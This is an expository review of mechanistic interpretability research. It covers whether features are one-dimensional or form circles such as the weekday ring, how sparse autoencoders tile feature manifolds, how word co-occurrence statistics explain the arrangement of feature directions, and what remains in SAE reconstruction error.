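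This is a counterexample to the claim that networks use only linear representations in Olah's sense. It shows that his definition can fail and that researchers can detect the failure. It is limited evidence against superposition in language models, because the networks were tiny and had a different architecture, and because the magnitude code was no longer their only solution once they had more room. Elhage and colleagues suspected in 2022 that networks would rarely pack several values into one number, and these results do not establish how rare this is.

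### Midnight on Tuesday

Olah also asked what distinguishes one multidimensional feature from several one-dimensional features that occur together. He proposed continuity as a sign of a single feature, and wrote that a model representing "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would be some evidence of this.

Engels and colleagues tried a similar test on Mistral 7B with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early version of each day lay somewhat towards the previous day and the late version towards the next. They also found "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January, in the SAE clusters. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), by Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues, gave further support, finding that distances along fitted curves of this kind matched the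 distances between the outputs they produced.

In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) studied the weekday circle by averaging the activations for each day and drawing a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They asked whether the parts of the curve between the days represent anything in the model. Most of their results come from Llama 3.1 8B.

They first moved the activation around the curve at constant speed in layer 2 and recorded the effects in later layers. The model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly between days. A map of the model's sensitivity to small changes had seven minima, one at each day, extending inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier studies had found that the activations a model normally produces tend to lie in regions of low sensitivity, so the map suggests seven separate states.

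The size of this effect depends on the direction of the change. For small movements along the curve, Llama was 3.7 times as sensitive at points between weekdays as at the weekdays themselves. The ratio was 6.7 for Mistral and 1.3 for GPT-2 XL. Averaged over all directions, the ratios were 1.12 for Llama, 1.30 for Mistral and 1.01 for GPT-2 XL. Blocking the weekday names as outputs weakened the pattern in Llama but did not remove it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how reliably low sensitivity identifies natural activations.

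The result also depends on the layer. Moving the activation in layer 28, close to the output, changed behaviour smoothly, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found. At that depth, a small change in the activation passes almost directly into the probabilities of the answers, so smooth outputs do not show that the model treats the intermediate points as intermediate days.

The time-of-day experiment comes closest to Olah's example. Gupta and colleagues combined 22 clock hours with the seven days in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}". Neighbouring days lay 44 to 60 degrees apart on the circle. If position on the circle changed continuously with the hour and each day's average lay near midday, midnight would be 22 to 30 degrees from that average, but the largest shift for any clock time was 6.3 degrees. The shifts went in the expected direction, towards the previous day for early hours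 and the next day for late ones, but phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

They also tested whether the model uses these shifts. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). An equal shift along a separate "late–early" direction moved the prediction up to 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore represents the time of day, but almost entirely outside the weekday plane.

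This outcome favours an older picture in which "midnight on Tuesday" is the sum of a feature for the day and a feature for the hour. The main direction for clock time was at 88 degrees to the weekday plane, which fits the expectation that separate features are nearly perpendicular. This is weak evidence, though, because a random direction in the model's 4,096 dimensions would be at about 89 degrees to any given plane.

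Ordinary text gave a similar result. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 web passages that ended in the name of a day. Activations for the same day typically lay 0.65 times the circle's radius from their average, while neighbouring days were 0.90 times the radius apart. They then put each of the seven days at the end of every passage and subtracted the passage's average activation over the seven versions. That distance fell to 0.23. Most of the apparent filling of the gaps between days came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together.

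### Whether discrete states restore one-dimensional features

If the weekday circle consists of seven separate states, it closely resembles the 2022 toy model, which placed five sparse features in a plane as a pentagon. Seven would form a heptagon. Days suit this arrangement because a token names only one of them. The overlap between neighbouring days would be cos 51.4° = 0.62, so a neuron that subtracts 0.62 before its ReLU responds only to its own day.

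The plane also contains superposition if it is described as holding seven one-dimensional features, but not if it is described as holding one continuous two-dimensional feature. A result that seemed to require a new kind of feature may therefore be an ordinary case of the original hypothesis. Olah's reasoning allows this, because no ray on a continuous circle is more natural than any other, whereas seven stand out in the sensitivity map.

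The toy model would still not explain the order of the days, because its loss does not depend on what the features mean. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive the circle of months from the regularity that how often two months occur together in language depends only on the interval between them. The anomaly is then about how directions are arranged instead of how many dimensions a feature has.

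Some observations fit seven one-dimensional features, one for each day, less well. In Mistral, "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and Gupta and colleagues did not test words of this kind. Separate features could also explain this position, because a weekend is a pair of days rather than a moment between them, and adding the two days' directions would put it in the same place. The result still shows that something meaningful can occupy the space between two days.

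Uncertainty poses a problem for both descriptions. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied which day was more likely. On a continuous circle, uncertainty would be expected to move the activation along the arc from one day to the other. Adding two half-strength day features would also place it between them. Instead, activations stayed close to one day's direction from the centre and moved inwards as the odds became more even, reaching a radius 21 to 27 per cent smaller than for definite statements.

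The inward movement fits Olah's idea that scaling represents intensity, which here would be confidence. No activations fall between the spokes, which suggests that the model settled on one of the two days. However, the researchers took these measurements at the full stop, and in web text they found that the weekday circle fades quickly after the day's token. The model may have stored information about the other day elsewhere.

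One example cannot re-establish the general claim that features are one-dimensional, and weekdays are a poor example because people use seven names for them and rarely need a value in between. Gupta and colleagues say this may make weekdays especially likely to look discrete, and they leave colour and other continuous concepts to future work. Showing that weekdays are discrete removes the best-known evidence for continuous features, but it does not show that no such features exist.

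### How sparse autoencoders divide a manifold

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for continuous features by starting with concepts that vary smoothly. In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, they found curved arrangements for age, temperature, colour and weekdays. Moving the activation from the average for one value to the average for the next changed the outputs gradually. They regard these shapes as beyond the scope of the linear representation hypothesis. Yet the model they propose instead, an "additive mixture of manifolds", is still a sum, in which each term is a point on a curve or surface. They adopted this model for analysis and did not claim that networks satisfy it.

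An SAE can represent such a shape in several ways:

- In compact capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the subspace that contains the shape, and the same latents are active at every point. Their strengths then serve as coordinates.
- In shattering, each latent covers one stretch of the shape, and hardly any two are active together.
- In dilution, many latents cover overlapping regions, and no small group accounts for the whole.

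Bhalla and colleagues use "tiling" for any arrangement in which latents cover local regions, including both shattering and dilution. They first tested SAEs on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions. The SAEs were best at capturing shapes compactly when about four latents were active at a time. With fewer active latents, they shattered the shapes, and with many more, they diluted them.

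For *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and kept only those that accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variance. None achieved compact capture. Reconstruction kept improving as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions that a shape occupied, which indicates dilution. In the representation of calendar years, some latents responded to the final digit and so activated every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. In the representation of temperature, one latent responded to cold weather at one end of the curve and another to extreme heat at the other.

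SAEs can't reliably show whether a feature is one-dimensional, because all their latents are one-dimensional. They divide a continuous curve into pieces, and each piece may have a sensible label. We would therefore expect latents that respond to individual weekdays whether the model has seven separate features or one circular feature that the SAE has divided. Several divisions can fit the same curve equally well, so two SAEs may divide it differently.

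Dilution may also explain why Engels and colleagues found so few circles. Their method grouped latents that pointed in similar directions. But latents that capture a plane compactly can be perpendicular to each other, and latents that tile a curve need not have similar directions either. Bhalla and colleagues instead used records of which latents are active together. They set sᵢ to +1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not, and fitted the model

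p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ).

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. After allowing for the other latents, Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other. Latents with strong connections of either sign probably belong to the same shape.

On three known manifolds, with three latents each, this method separated the groups clearly, while similarity of direction did not. It also recovered manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, although these were not specified in advance, and found a previously unknown one for imprecision in scientific measurements. These are individual successes, so they do not give a rate to compare with one cluster in a thousand. Bhalla and colleagues also call such searches unreliable, because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

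### New predictions from multidimensional features

Olah's redefinition only removed a restriction, so any new predictions had to come from assumptions that others added. Engels and colleagues added one by arguing that irreducible features would leave clusters of similar SAE directions. They searched for these clusters and found circles for weekdays and months, and exchanging points on those circles changed the models' answers. Their revision is progressive by Lakatos's criteria, although the evidence is limited to a handful of features.

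The argument about clusters does little to support the core of the superposition hypothesis. It needs only a circle in the activations and a penalty on the number of active latents, so it would work equally well in a network with fewer features than dimensions.

Two stronger claims about the circles have failed. Llama 3.1 8B does not compute weekday and month answers by rotating around them, and its weekday circle does not represent times of day as continuous positions between the days. Neither failure threatens the redefinition, because Olah's definition permits continuous features without requiring any particular feature to be continuous. If "midnight on Tuesday" had fallen halfway to Wednesday, the circle would have counted as one two-dimensional feature. Since it did not, the circle can count as seven one-dimensional features, and the representation is still a sum of features either way.

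In a harder test, researchers would predict the shape before examining the activations. For colour, they could predict that intermediate hues lie on the arc between red and yellow, that ordinary text about orange produces activations there, and that moving an early layer's activation along the arc gradually changes later judgements of hue. Bhalla and colleagues found that outputs changed smoothly when they moved the activation in layer 19, but Gupta and colleagues' results for weekdays show why such a test also needs to start in an early layer.

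## Meaningful arrangement of feature directions

The days of the week lie in calendar order around the weekday circle, whether the circle is one feature or seven. This order is unexplained if directions overlap only because the model has more features than dimensions. Jake Mendel used the ordered days to make a general objection in 2024, in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*. Other researchers have since tried to derive the order from the statistics of text.

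### Mendel's argument

Mendel begins from the standard that a researcher understands an activation space if they can explain it to somebody else, in terms both understand, well enough for that person to build a space that works the same way. A researcher with an SAE would give that person a list of features, described in words, and a record of when each is active. If the superposition hypothesis is right, that person could then assign the features almost any set of nearly perpendicular directions.

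Mendel argues that even if SAEs had no reconstruction error and every feature description were exact, a copy of the activation space built from those descriptions would lack the meaningful arrangement of the original feature directions. A researcher could supply the dictionary of directions too, but it is a huge table of numbers that nobody understands, and supplying it would explain no more than supplying the network's weights. Superposition is therefore an incomplete account of the activation space.

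The weak point is the claim that the copy would work less well. Later layers might ignore the order, or someone could rewrite their weights to read the new directions. Gupta and colleagues point out that geometry can reflect regularities in the data without being used in the computation, and Llama 3.1 8B does not do month arithmetic by moving around its circle of months. Mendel thought the arrangement was very likely important for computation, but the essay gives evidence only that it exists.

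Two of the three possibilities Mendel saw for explaining these arrangements are as follows. There may be no general theory, in which case researchers have to explain each arrangement, such as a circle or a tetrahedron, separately. Alternatively, a theory of how features are placed may supplement superposition. The closest idea to such a theory in 2024 was Anthropic's suggestion that feature splitting links features in a tree, but it is hard to see how a tree could produce a circle.

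Mendel gave a substantial probability to the remaining possibility, that a new theory will supersede superposition and explain the success of SAEs as a side effect. In a space where every sentence on the internet is a point and distance measures difference in meaning, sentences about blue things would form a cluster, sentences about boats would form another, and a sentence about a blue boat would lie in both. These clusters would be real, but they would result from arranging the sentences by meaning. If training an SAE resembles looking for clusters, SAEs could do well even on a network that does not build its activations out of separate features.

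### Maps and families of latents

Much of Mendel's evidence came from UMAP, a method that plots points from a high-dimensional space on a flat map while trying to keep neighbours together. Mendel argued that if the descriptions of the features contained everything important, such a map would be a random mess, but maps of SAE directions show neighbourhoods of related latents. For example, *Llama Scope* (2024), which presents a large set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, started with a latent that responds to historical disasters and collected the 36 latents with the most similar directions from three SAEs. According to GPT-4o's descriptions, all of them concerned wars, pandemics, natural disasters or similar harms.

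Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, tested whether such neighbourhoods could be accidental. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which of an SAE's roughly 16,000 latents were active within the same 256 tokens. They grouped the latents first by which ones were active together, and then by the similarity of their directions. The two groupings agreed more than shuffled ones did, by 954 standard deviations. A classifier could also predict a latent's group from its direction, and its accuracy was 74 standard deviations higher than with random directions. One group consisted mainly of latents for code and mathematics.

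These figures rule out a random scatter, but they do not measure how much of the arrangement is meaningful. At a smaller scale, the same team looked for parallelograms among SAE directions, like the one formed by "man", "woman", "king" and "queen", and at first found mostly noise. Removing irrelevant directions, such as one for word length, made the parallelograms much clearer in the model's activations.

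The families are not simply near-copies of one direction. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that latents in one layer of Gemma 2 2B are much closer to their nearest neighbours than random directions would be, but few are nearly parallel to them.

### The reply from correlations

The best reply to Mendel starts from the fact that superposition never required a random arrangement. In the 2022 toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, correlated features tended to have perpendicular directions. When there wasn't enough room for that, their directions were as close together as possible, and with even less room they merged into one. Features that rarely occurred together tended to have opposite directions. On this view, disaster features form a family because they occur in the same texts. One reader of Mendel's essay argued more generally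 that the correlations between all pairs of features determine the whole arrangement, apart from an overall rotation.

Mendel had anticipated this and was unsure whether a large table of correlations counts as something a person understands. Another reader thought bringing in the correlations was "giving the entire game away", because the full set is nearly equivalent to the directions.

Who is right depends on which correlations are meant. If they are the overlaps ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ between directions, the reply is true but explains nothing, because a list of all the overlaps is the arrangement. For 16,384 latents, that list would contain about 134 million numbers. If they are how often features are active together, the reply is informative, since researchers could measure them in text without examining the network's internals, but it could be false. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When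 Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compared latents from different SAEs for the same layer. They proved that even with perfect reconstruction, two latents can have the same direction and never be active together, or perpendicular directions and always be active together.

The reply must explain why the co-occurrence of features would affect the overlap of their directions, and the obvious candidate for the link is the training task. It therefore needs to derive the arrangement of directions from a training task and the statistics of the data. Two papers from early 2026 provide such a derivation.

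### Interference that helps

Prieto and colleagues kept the 2022 network but gave it features from real text. Each input represented a passage of Wikipedia as a list of 10,000 entries, one for each of 10,000 common words, with a 1 if the word occurred in the passage and a 0 if it didn't. The network compressed the list into m dimensions and was trained to reconstruct it.

Two features that are always active together show why overlap can be useful in such data. Give both of them the direction 1/√2 in a single dimension. The activation is then h = (f₁ + f₂)/√2, and the reading of the first feature is

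h/√2 = ½f₁ + ½f₂.

The second term is interference, but because f₂ equals f₁, it supplies the missing half. More generally, if two features have equal variance and correlation ρ, a linear decoder can recover (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance of each. This fraction is one half for independent features, as in the earlier example with opposite directions, and one for features that are always equal.

For a linear network with many features, the best solution keeps the m directions in which the data vary most. If the data vary in no more than m directions, the interference in feature i is (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ, which is proportional to the feature itself, and the squared lengths of the feature directions add up to m. Filtering interference with a ReLU instead needs feature directions of about length one, so their squared lengths add up to about n, the number of features. Weight decay, which penalises large weights,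 should therefore favour helpful interference over filtering, as should a narrow layer.

Both expectations held. In a test with 12 artificial features, each correlated with its neighbours on a circle, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. Networks with six to ten dimensions mostly arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 12 dimensions every feature had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. With the Wikipedia data, a 200-dimensional network grouped words into clusters such as sports and proper names. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

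The months formed a circle in calendar order, and a linear decoder recovered them with an R² of 0.98. Words such as "Christmas" lay near the months in which they are common. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network gave it a value of 0.2 instead of 1. In 81 per cent of the passages containing it, interference from the other words brought the value closer to 1. The ReLU and a negative offset prevented false positives in passages that mentioned related words but not "Christmas".

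This derivation is less secure for language models. Prieto and colleagues reproduced the clusters and the circle of months in a two-layer transformer, the architecture of modern language models, but they trained it to recall which words had already appeared, not to predict the next one. In their work, "December" and "January" are correlated because they occur in the same passage. A token in a language model names only one month, so the explanation applies there only if the activation also represents the surrounding words.

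Correlations also cannot explain every meaningful arrangement. In another experiment, a network learned to tell which compass direction one American city lies in from another. No pair of cities appeared twice, so there were no correlations to exploit, yet a linear probe could read the coordinates of cities not used to train it with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only those coordinates lowered the network's accuracy from 98 to 93 per cent, while removing them lowered it to 22 per cent. Prieto and colleagues call such features value-coding, because the strength along a direction represents a quantity, such as longitude, rather than the presence of something. They may be an exception to Olah's rule that scaling a feature only makes it more intense, since doubling a stored longitude gives a different place.

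### From word statistics to circles

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, started from word embeddings, the simple models that give each word one fixed vector. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and Pᵢ the probability of word i. Their association is

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

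which is positive if the words occur together more often than chance. Earlier work had shown that training approximately makes the inner product ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ match Mᵢⱼ, as far as the number of dimensions allows.

The main assumption is a symmetry: the association between two months depends only on the interval between them. In Wikipedia this is nearly true. Suppose the association between months k apart were exactly cos(2πk/12). Placing month i on a circle at the angle θᵢ = 2πi/12 would then reproduce every association, because

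cos θᵢ cos θⱼ + sin θᵢ sin θⱼ = cos(θᵢ − θⱼ).

Any other symmetric pattern of this kind is a sum of such waves, with periods of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, and each wave contributes at most two coordinates. Real associations fall roughly exponentially with the interval, so the size of the nth wave is approximately proportional to 1/√(1 + (πσn)²), where σ is the distance over which the association fades, in half-years. The yearly wave is the largest, so the months look like a circle from the most informative angle, and the smaller waves bend the circle out of its plane. The same reasoning gives an open curve for historical years, because they do not repeat.

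Researchers had already found circles of months, curves of years and readable coordinates in language models. Karkada and colleagues added two predictions. The embeddings of years, plotted along any two of their main directions, should trace Lissajous curves, the looping figures that two waves of different frequencies produce together. And when a linear probe reads the year from only the first r directions, its squared error should fall roughly as 1/r. Both predictions held for embeddings trained on Wikipedia. The curves had kinks at the two world wars, where the symmetry fails because Wikipedia has unusually many articles about the wars.

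The team estimated σ from the text, not from the embeddings, so the predictions could have failed. The predicted frequencies and relative sizes of the waves were right, but their predicted absolute sizes were usually wrong. On Worrall's account, the already known circles also support the theory, because nobody had to adjust it to produce them.

Karkada and colleagues removed the direct evidence for the order of the months by setting every association between two months to zero. In the 1,000-dimensional embeddings they then computed for 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order. They attributed this to the many other words that are seasonal. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August". To check this, they built embeddings from only the 12 months and ten seasonal words, again without any association between months, and the months still appeared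 in order. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months no longer appeared in order.

In Gemma 2 2B, the activations for months and years were close to the predicted shapes, and maps of the American states broadly agreed with a version of the theory based on geographical distance. A theory of word statistics does not cover some exceptions. Years that end in the same digits had similar activations because the model reads a year digit by digit. The main direction among the states separated two-token names, such as "West Virginia", from shorter ones, and the team left it out of the comparison. "May" was out of place on the circle when it stood alone, since it is also a verb, but it moved into place over the layers when the prompt made clear that it was a month. The theory cannot explain that movement because it gives every word a fixed vector.

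### Room for every feature

Karkada and colleagues' derivation does not need superposition. Their theorems assume at least as many dimensions as the table of associations requires, and most of their analysis uses one embedding dimension per word. All the words could then have perpendicular directions, but the directions for the months still overlap because the training task requires it.

The two papers' results differ at that width. Without weight decay, Prieto and colleagues' network separates the months completely once there is room, because its task is to report which words were present and overlap only causes errors. Which result applies to language models depends on which paper's task is more like theirs. One could test this by training small language models with the same vocabulary, some with fewer dimensions than words and some with more, and checking whether the circle of months in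 their embeddings disappears in the wider ones. Evidence from Gemma 2 2B can't settle the question, because the model has 256,000 tokens and only 2,304 dimensions, so a circle there is consistent with both papers.

Even Prieto and colleagues' mechanism does not always depend on a shortage of dimensions. Two features that are always equal could have separate directions in a two-dimensional layer, with squared lengths adding up to 2. A shared direction gives the same perfect reconstruction with a total of only 1, so weight decay favours it although a dimension is free. It is also doubtful whether two features that never differ are really two. When a linear decoder recovers every feature perfectly, the data vary in no more directions than the layer has, so the features can outnumber the dimensions only if some are linear functions of others. Shi and colleagues show that if n features are instead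 uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, any linear readout from m dimensions leaves a total squared error of at least n − m.

A feature can have a meaningful position even when the network has stored it poorly. In Prieto and colleagues' networks, words with an R² below 0.3 still clustered by meaning. These words are not in superposition by their definition, which requires accurate recovery.

| Prediction | Was it new? | Result | Does it require more features than dimensions? |
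|---|---|---|---|
| Years trace Lissajous curves (Karkada and colleagues) | Yes | Confirmed in word embeddings | No |
| The error in reading years falls as 1/r (Karkada and colleagues) | Yes | Confirmed in word embeddings | No |
| Weight decay strengthens clusters (Prieto and colleagues) | Yes | Confirmed in small autoencoders | No |
| Clusters and circles fade as the layer widens (Prieto and colleagues) | Partly, since the preferences found in 2022 imply it | Confirmed in small autoencoders | Yes |

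Replacing independent features with correlated ones was therefore a progressive revision, but its success gives superposition little support. The most impressive successes came from a theory about learning from co-occurrence, which would do equally well if networks never represented more features than they have dimensions. Counting them as evidence for superposition would be an example of the tacking paradox. The core helped to predict the effect of width, but neither paper tested this on a language model.

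*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proves that features in toy models settle into regular shapes, such as polygons, once they have used up the available capacity. This theory does depend on limited capacity, but it doesn't explain why feature directions are arranged meaningfully, because the shape does not determine which feature goes in which corner.

Of Mendel's three options, this work is closest to a supplement. It explains the order of concepts that vary along a scale or around a cycle, and it is compatible with superposition but does not depend on it. Karkada and colleagues say that the geometry of hierarchical concepts, such as kinds of animal, remains unexplained, so there is still no similar derivation for the tree-like families that Mendel also pointed to.

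## The part of activations that sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct

Dense latents, weekday circles and families of related directions are patterns in what SAEs recover from activations, but SAEs also miss part of the activations. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet missed up to 35 per cent of the variance. Using SAEs to list a model's features relies on the missing part shrinking towards noise as dictionaries grow. However, it shrinks more and more slowly, and much of it is predictable.

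### Three meanings of "dark matter"

Researchers often call the missing part "dark matter", but they use the name for at least three different measurements. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures reconstruction error directly:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖².

Here x̂ is again the SAE's reconstruction of x, x̄ is the average activation, and E is the average over tokens. The FVU is 1 minus the reconstruction's R².

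A single direction with very large variance can make the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) misleading. In many language models, a few huge values at certain tokens put most of the variance along one direction. If that direction holds a share q of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the FVU for everything else is about 1/(1 − q) times the reported figure. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on the open model Qwen 2.5 7B that explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside this direction unexplained. Across the models they tested, SAEs with 64 active latents left 12 to 33 per cent of the variance outside this direction unexplained.

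The second measurement comes from circuit tracing, in which researchers draw a graph of how latents influence one another and the model's output. Error nodes represent whatever the latents miss. The replacement score is the share of influence from input to output that travels along paths without an error node. Shi and colleagues give the scores from an Anthropic study of an 18-layer model. Ten million transcoder latents confined to single layers scored 0.37, and the same number spanning several layers scored 0.61, which means that 39 per cent of the influence still passed through error nodes in the better case.

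Shorter paths may account for most of that improvement. The share of influence that avoided error nodes at a single step barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.80, but the average path shrank from 3.7 steps to 2.3. If each step were independent, the scores would be 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 and 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60, which are close to the measured scores.

For the third measurement, Anthropic's researchers judged that their graphs satisfactorily explained about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. This share of prompts can't be converted into a share of influence or of variance. Only the FVU measures reconstruction error itself, so it bears most directly on whether activations are sparse sums.

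### Predicting the error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error as an object in its own right. They took existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and collected about 247,000 activations. For each SAE, they used 150,000 of these to fit two linear predictions of the error e(x) = x − x̂, and tested them on the rest:

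e(x) ≈ Bx + b

‖e(x)‖² ≈ a·x + c

The first regression predicts the whole error vector from the activation. Its R², averaged over coordinates, ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 and was lower for wider SAEs and for those with more active latents. The second predicts only the error's squared length, and its R² ranged from 0.70 to 0.95. The activation predicted the size of the error much better than the number of active latents, the activation's length or the model's loss did. Token identity predicted it better than the activation only in the first few layers.

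Missing features would make both an SAE's error and the squared length of that error linearly predictable from the activation x. Suppose the SAE has failed to learn some features whose directions wᵢ are unit vectors perpendicular to each other and to everything it has learned. Each of these features is either off or on with a fixed strength sᵢ. The error is then the sum of sᵢwᵢ over the missing features that are on, and a linear projection of x recovers it exactly. If a is the sum of sᵢwᵢ over all the missing features, then a·x is the sum of sᵢ² over those that are on, which is the squared length of the error.

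A dense Gaussian component g in its own subspace would also make the error vector predictable, but not the error's squared length. Reversing the sign of g reverses any linear function a·g but leaves ‖g‖² unchanged, so the two are uncorrelated. However, g could make up much of the error without lowering the second R² by much if it has many dimensions, because its length would then hardly vary from token to token.

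Engels and colleagues called the predicted part of the error vector linear error and the remainder nonlinear error. In the middle layers, with the number of active latents held fixed, the nonlinear error was about the same size at every dictionary width. Nearly all the reduction in error from widening the dictionary was in the linear error. In some other layers, the nonlinear error also fell a little.

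Tokens that were hard for a small sparse autoencoder (SAE) to reconstruct were also hard for larger ones. Multiplying the small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's squared error on that token well, though less well when the two SAEs differed more in width.

The researchers then took one SAE with about 16,000 latents, whose linear and nonlinear errors were of similar size, and trained a new SAE on each part of its error. The new SAEs left 54 per cent of the linear part and 59 per cent of the nonlinear part unexplained. Latents from the linear part also scored about five percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test. These differences are consistent with the idea that the linear part contains more unlearned features, but they are small. Both parts were hard to reconstruct, and neither result shows that they differ in kind.

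The split may also be unreliable when features are in superposition. In one check, the team used an SAE's own reconstructions as artificial activations and added known amounts of noise. Their estimates had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the noise when it was added in two different places. In another check, they built activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions and removed some of the features. The nonlinear share should have stayed constant, but it changed with the number of missing features even without noise. The researchers point out that random directions are a poor substitute for real ones. Still, a missing feature that overlaps with learned features can evidently end up in the "nonlinear" part.

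### A floor in the fitted curve

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents per token, Engels and colleagues fitted this curve to the FVU of SAEs with N latents:

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × N^(−0.317).

The second term halves each time the dictionary becomes about nine times wider. The first term is constant, so the curve implies that 18.6 per cent of the variance would remain unexplained at unlimited width.

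That floor is an extrapolation. A power law without any floor, 0.311 × (N/16,384)^(−0.084), gives the same values at both 16,384 and 1,048,576 latents:

| Latents | FVU from the fitted curve | FVU without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| 131,072 | 0.251 | 0.261 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.219 | 0.219 |
| About 1 billion | 0.190 | 0.123 |

The curves differ by only about one percentage point between the two widths where they agree. Telling them apart would require accurate measurements of SAEs that differ only in width, but the SAEs used for the fit had only approximately the same number of active latents.

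The curve without a floor also has a plausible cause, since very rare features alone could produce a curve that seems to level off. Suppose the i-th most important feature contributes variance in proportion to 1/i^(1 + b), and an SAE learns the N most important. Together, the features it misses then contribute variance roughly in proportion to N^(−b). With b = 0.084, each feature's contribution falls roughly as 1/i^1.08. This is close to Zipf's law, by which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank.

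Even a real floor would apply only at the chosen level of sparsity. If every activation were the sum of 75 equally strong, perpendicular features and the SAE could use only 60 latents, the FVU would be 15/75, or 0.2, however wide the dictionary was. The activations would still be sparse sums of features, as the hypothesis says, but with more active features than the SAE allows. Shi and colleagues add that no known result about interference predicts the fitted constant, because the bounds on interference apply to reading features with a linear decoder, whereas an SAE's encoder is nonlinear.

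### Five explanations of the error

Researchers have suggested several causes for the missing part, and each implies something different about wider dictionaries.

| Suggested cause | Expected effect of more latents | Distinctive test |
|---|---|---|
| Very rare features | The error keeps falling slowly | SAEs trained on a narrow subject recover more of it |
| A dense component | The error stops falling | A separate, non-sparse channel removes it |
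| Shrinkage and dead latents | The gain depends on the quality of training | A better encoder or more live latents remove it |
| Curved features | The error falls as latents divide each curve more finely | The error is largest between neighbouring latents |
| Features spread over layers | Part of the error remains | Other layers' latents predict it |

In Anthropic's July 2024 notes, Chris Olah argued that SAEs miss many rare features. An SAE with 13 million latents had found features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Assuming at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, Olah inferred that the model has at least 100 times as many features as the SAE had found. He called these rare features "dark matter" and thought it might be effectively impossible to find those below a certain frequency.

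The argument assumes that a model needs a dedicated feature to represent a particular coffee shop. It might instead combine features for the neighbourhood, the type of business and the words in the shop's name. A huge number of features also doesn't imply a large error, because the error depends on how many missing features are active at once. If 60 learned features of equal strength accounted for 81 per cent of the variance, explaining the missing 19 per cent would require about 14 more features of the same strength to be active on a typical token, all of them too rare for the dictionary to include.

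O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, tested a consequence of the rare-feature account. An SAE trained on general text has to use most of its latents for common patterns, so an SAE trained only on medical text should learn medical features that a general one misses. They trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, using layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. On medical text, these SAEs explained about 15 to 20 per cent more variance than general SAEs of the same widths. A linear prediction also accounted for less of their error, which is expected if the linearly predictable part of the error consists largely of unlearned features.

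The medical SAEs' better reconstruction is the best evidence for missing features, but the comparison favours them. About 183,000 of the 195,000 examples came from a single collection of exam questions, all converted to one format. An SAE trained on such uniform text might reconstruct it better by learning its common patterns, without finding any rare medical concepts. The researchers did find interpretable latents for conditions such as infectious mononucleosis, which suggests that some of the improvement came from medical concepts, but they did not measure how much came from rare ones.

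The case for a dense component rests partly on a control experiment in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the OpenAI paper that first reported a floor. The team trained SAEs on Gaussian noise with as many dimensions as GPT-2 small's activations. The error fell roughly as N^(−0.04), where N is the dictionary's width, compared with N^(−0.26) for the real activations. At these rates, a dictionary 64 times as wide would cut the error by about 15 per cent for noise and 66 per cent for activations. A Gaussian part of an activation would therefore look almost like a floor, but the experiment does not show that activations contain one.

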